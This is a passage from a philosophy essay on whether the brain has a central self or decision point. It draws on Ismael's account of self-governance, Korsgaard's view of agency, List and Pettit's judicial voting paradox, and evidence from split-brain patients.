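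The recordings are even weaker evidence about people. Each mouse had learned one task with two possible answers, and the analysis covered only trials on which it started to move within two seconds. Nobody knows whether a person choosing a career uses the same kind of process. The map is also of limited use for split-brain research because the probes covered only the left side of the forebrain, so it can't show how two hemispheres reach the same choice. Newer probes may help show where choices begin. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, used them to trace where and when decision signals emerged in more than 20 regions as mice performed learned sequences of licks.

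Together, these studies make it unlikely that the brain makes quick choices between movements in a single place. They don't rule out a single process spread over many areas, and someone defending a single decision point could accept that weaker claim. But a process that spans the cortex, the midbrain and the cerebellum involves most of the agent's brain, so it is not something inside the agent that decides on its behalf.

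### Governing without a governor

The philosopher Jenann Ismael accepts that no part of the brain is in charge, but denies that this makes a person like a shoal of fish, which turns together without a leader. She distinguishes self-organising systems, such as shoals, termite colonies and traffic, from self-governing ones, such as a country with a working parliament.

In a self-organising system, each part responds to its neighbours, and order emerges from these responses. In a self-governing system, the parts pool what they know and use it to decide what is best for the whole. Suppose three herders share a pasture. An extra cow is worth 3 to its owner but reduces the value of the grass to each of the three herders by 1.5. Each herder gains 1.5 by adding a cow, whatever the others do, so all three add one and each ends up with 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. If they met and considered the effect on all three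 of them together, they would find that each extra cow loses them 1.5 in total, and agree to add none. Self-organisation doesn't always turn out badly, and Ismael allows that in an ideal free market the common good may emerge without anyone aiming at it.

Much of what happens in a person is self-organised, including the heartbeat, the immune system and a good deal of balance and walking. But people also have what Ismael calls a deliberative standpoint. They can weigh impulses from hunger, tiredness and anger against each other and against longer-term plans, then settle on what is best overall. Ismael connects this standpoint with three kinds of unity.

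Synthetic unity comes from fitting information from different sources into one picture. Detectives do this when they work out that a bang one witness heard and a flash another saw happened at the same moment, which gives them an account of more than any single witness observed. The brain combines sight, sound and touch in the same way, which is how a person can tell that the thing they hear is the thing they see.

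A system has a single voice when it can also state its own opinions and is answerable for their consistency. Two judges on a court may contradict each other without either having made a mistake, but a court that contradicts itself has made one. Ismael thinks that speaking for the whole in this way often makes the statement true. A jury has not reached a verdict until its foreman announces one, and a person who says "I'll take the job" is making a decision, not describing one. The patient's promise to replace the cup is a statement of this kind, while his false explanation of the push was only a report.

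Unified control comes when that voice guides the parts, as when citizens obey the laws they voted for, or when someone who has decided to leave a party gets up and finds her coat. The guidance can be light. Ismael compares some people to companies whose boards meddle in everything and others to companies whose boards step in only now and then. An activity can be a person's own even if they never deliberated about it, just as a government is responsible for secret operations its parliament never voted on.

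None of these kinds of unity requires a central place. On Ismael's view, looking for the self among the neurons is like visiting a company's headquarters and expecting to meet the company in the halls.

Ismael's account still conflicts with the view that a self is nothing more than what people credit actions to. Suppose the newspaper and all the residents of a town credit everything that happens there to "the Council", although no council has ever met. If crediting were enough, the Council would be an agent. Ismael has to say that it is not, because nobody gathers information or makes decisions for the town, and nothing that happens there depends on such a decision. Dennett would instead judge the Council by how well the story helps people make sense of what happens, and this one would help them very little.

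It is hard to say how much guidance is enough. Ismael concedes that people may govern themselves less, and explain their actions afterwards more, than they suppose. If Gazzaniga's interpreter only ever explained actions afterwards, people would be much like the town with the imaginary Council. The evidence from intact brains doesn't support anything so extreme. People who chose between homes could usually say which features had guided them, and someone who decides to look only at flats near the station often ends up living near the station. Nobody has measured what share of a person's actions depends on decisions like this, and Ismael doesn't say what share she would require.

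The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that a movement counts as an action only if it comes from the agent as a whole, and not from something at work in the agent. Following Plato, she compares the agent to a city. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has not gone to war. It goes to war when its soldiers attack on the orders of its rulers, because its constitution makes those orders the city's own. Likewise, on her view, if I am simply moved by my strongest desire, such as a desire for a drink, I have not acted. I act when I take the desire as a reason, according to the principles that make me one agent.

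By this test, the woman whose left hand pulled off the dress she was putting on did not take it off. The patient who pushed the cup is a harder case, because he had agreed to follow the instructions on the screen. Ismael describes a committee that agrees on a plan and then breaks up, with each member carrying out part of it. If the patient agreed as a whole to follow the instructions, the push was his, much as the members' actions are the committee's.

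Korsgaard's condition is demanding. People often act while part of them objects. If someone eats a third slice of cake after resolving not to, we still count eating it as her action. Korsgaard can answer that agents are unified to different degrees, and that an action can be a poor example of one. But then the condition no longer clearly separates actions from mere movements.

### A verdict that most of the judges reject

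An opinion can belong to a court as a whole and not to its individual judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give the example of three judges who must decide whether a man owes damages. Under the law, he does if he had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
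| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but a court that voted on all three questions would contradict itself by finding that the contract was valid, that the man broke it, and that he owes nothing.

The court can avoid this by voting only on the final question. It would then find for the man, but the majority would not agree on a reason, because Judge B thinks he kept the contract and Judge C thinks there wasn't one. Or the court can vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion that follows. The man then has to pay, and that verdict is the court's even though two of the three judges believe he shouldn't have to.

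Each of the three judges can answer the two premises in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and six of them produce the clash. With more judges or more premises, there are more ways for it to happen. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, treats all the judges alike, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes let its earlier answers overrule what most members think about a later question.

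Nobody inside the court controls it. The clerk who counts the votes decides nothing, and Judge A, who agreed with the verdict, had no more influence than the other judges. The court is not an extra being in addition to the judges either, since their votes and the voting rule completely determine its verdict. Yet the court itself has to keep its judgements consistent, and an appeal would overturn its verdict.

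The court example applies only partly to brains, because judges are already agents who agreed to follow the court's procedure, and neurons have not agreed to anything. The example shows that an agent can hold an opinion that most of its members reject, but it doesn't show that an agent can be made of parts that aren't agents. To support that second claim, Ismael relies on how the brain fits information together before anyone makes a judgment.

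### What the surgery takes away

Split-brain patients help answer this question because surgery cut connections between parts of their brains without removing a central place, and it did not impair the three kinds of unity equally.

| Kind of unity | When a word reaches one hemisphere in the laboratory | In daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Information in one picture | Mostly lost, though location may get across | Largely kept, because moving the eyes shows both hemispheres the same things |
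| A single voice | Kept, but the voice lacks some of the information | Kept |
| Control by that voice | Lost for the action that the word caused | Largely kept, though some patients' left hands disobey |

In the KEY/RING trial, one hemisphere sees "key" and the other sees "ring". Neither can pass its word to the other, so neither can conclude "keyring". An intact brain can draw that conclusion even though it too may lack a single place where decisions happen, so the patient's problem is the lost connection between the hemispheres rather than the lack of a centre.

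In everyday life, a split-brain patient's two hemispheres usually have the same information, and the patient acts like one agent. But hemispheres with the same memories and surroundings could agree without sharing a standpoint. They share one only if the conclusions of one hemisphere can guide the other.

Speech is one way this could happen. When a patient says "I'm going to the shop", both hemispheres hear it. Jurors also communicate by speaking, with no direct connection between their brains, and Ismael counts a jury as an agent, so she has no reason to require a direct connection between the hemispheres. Schechter does require one for a single thinker, but she allows that two thinkers can make up one person. The two accounts are compatible if the patient is a single self-governing whole containing two thinkers.

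Schechter and Ismael differ about whether the right hemisphere is an agent by itself. Schechter thinks it is in some patients, because its own aims guide what it does. Ismael requires a subject to state its opinions as its own, which a right hemisphere that can't produce language would find hard. P.S.'s right hemisphere came close to meeting this requirement by answering questions with Scrabble tiles, so on Ismael's account it has a better claim to be an agent than most right hemispheres do.

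How well saying a decision aloud guides a patient's actions also varies. It might do little to guide the left hand of TJ, the German patient whose left hand often failed to follow spoken requests. Experimenters could measure the effect by showing a rule such as "choose the blue objects" only to a patient's speaking hemisphere, then testing the left hand before and after the patient says the rule aloud. If the left hand followed the rule only afterwards, speech would be carrying some of the information between the hemispheres that the corpus callosum carries in other people.

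### One body in one world

Split-brain patients nearly always say that they feel like one person, and this can be explained without supposing that their hemispheres share much. In *Singularity and consciousness*, de Haan, Scholte and colleagues (2021) suggest that even in healthy people, seeing, hearing, remembering and thinking go on largely in parallel without coming together. On their account, the sense of being one arises because a person has to act. A person could do many things but has only one body and one world to act in, so their intentions have to fit together even if their experiences don't. Speech has the same constraint, since nobody can say two things at once.

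Korsgaard used the divided brain to make a similar argument about agents in 1989. If the two halves of someone's brain disagreed about what to do, and each sent its own orders to the muscles, the person would get nothing done. The halves have to find some way of settling the matter, because they have only one body to act with. On her view, people are unified because they need to act, and they don't first have to discover some deeper unity. A patient with one hand on each side of a sliding door still has that need but has lost the means of settling disagreements between the halves.

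De Haan and colleagues support their idea with other disorders. Some people with brain damage don't notice one side of the world, or are unaware that they are paralysed, yet still feel like one person. The sense of self can instead break down in schizophrenia, in depersonalisation (feeling detached from oneself) and under some drugs. The researchers conclude that being conscious of things and feeling like one person depend on different systems. But the drugs often distort perception too, so the contrast is less neat than they suggest.

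De Haan and colleagues also scanned DDC, the patient who had been able to answer with either hand. They report substantial overlap between his brain activity at rest and ten networks that other researchers had found in healthy people, but no match scored higher than 0.22 on their measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. Five of his seven matching patterns were fairly symmetrical across the hemispheres. They propose that structures below the cortex keep his intentions unified. Scans of four German patients with complete cuts, however, showed much weaker links between the hemispheres. One patient's scan is little evidence, and de Haan and colleagues call part of their hypothesis speculative.

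The idea would be easier to test if it made a prediction about people who aren't acting. Someone lying motionless in the dark with no plans still seems to feel like one person. De Haan and colleagues could reply that the system for planning actions keeps running even when it has nothing to plan. But if that reply is always available, no experience of this kind could count against the idea.

Even if they are right, they have explained why patients feel like one agent, which is different from being one. They make this distinction themselves, noting that two agents in a split brain could each mistakenly think they were the only one. An agent in Ismael's sense needs to integrate its information and decisions. Sharing a body gives the hemispheres a strong reason to do this but doesn't guarantee that they will.

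### Who does the crediting?

If a self is whatever people credit actions to, somebody has to do the crediting. A person who says "I did that" seems to need a self already to say it. If an earlier act of crediting produced that self, somebody must have performed that act too, and so on.

The regress starts only if whatever assigns credit for an action must be the self that receives it. In a split-brain patient, the two can differ. The speaking hemisphere produces the words "I did that", and the credit goes to the whole patient, including the hemisphere that began the movement. A jury's foreman likewise announces a verdict that belongs to the jury. But the foreman is a person, so this example doesn't stop the regress. That also requires some way of assigning credit that doesn't need a person.

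At least one simple kind of agent has no single place where it decides. In the comparator model, a subtraction can mark a movement as one's own, and nobody has to perform the subtraction, just as nobody had to judge the evidence for it to reach the monkey's threshold. Dennett's imaginary robot goes further and tells a story about "Gilbert" with no self behind the story.

Ismael builds the subject up in a similar order. The brain combines sights, sounds and touches through processes that involve no judgement, producing a point of view on the world. Once a system with a point of view states its opinions as its own and checks them against each other, there is an "I" that thinks, and once these opinions guide what it does, there is an "I" that acts. Each stage uses only what the earlier ones provide, so none of them needs a finished self. She calls the unity of the self "the product of, rather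 than a precondition for" this process. She adds that a point of view comes with an occupant "for free", because "there is a point of view" and "there is a subject with that point of view" are two ways of describing the same fact.

The step to stating opinions as one's own probably needs other people. Parents tell a baby "You threw your spoon!" long before the baby can say "I threw it", and a child learns to take credit and blame from people who already do both. Ismael leaves it open whether a system could reach this stage without any social life. If it couldn't, the regress seems to return over generations, since the first people to take credit would have had nobody to learn from. Language raises the same puzzle, because every child learns to speak from speakers, but simpler ways of communicating could turn into language by small steps, without a first speaker who had a complete language.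 Similarly, animals that can tell their own movements from others', and that keep track of who did what, would be a reasonable start for giving and taking credit.

This answers the objection for actions. It won't satisfy someone who thinks every experience needs a subject who was already there to have it. They would say Ismael has explained how a brain comes to talk and act as one "I", but that the "I" that feels things has to exist already. She would reply that once the point of view exists, there is no further subject to look for.
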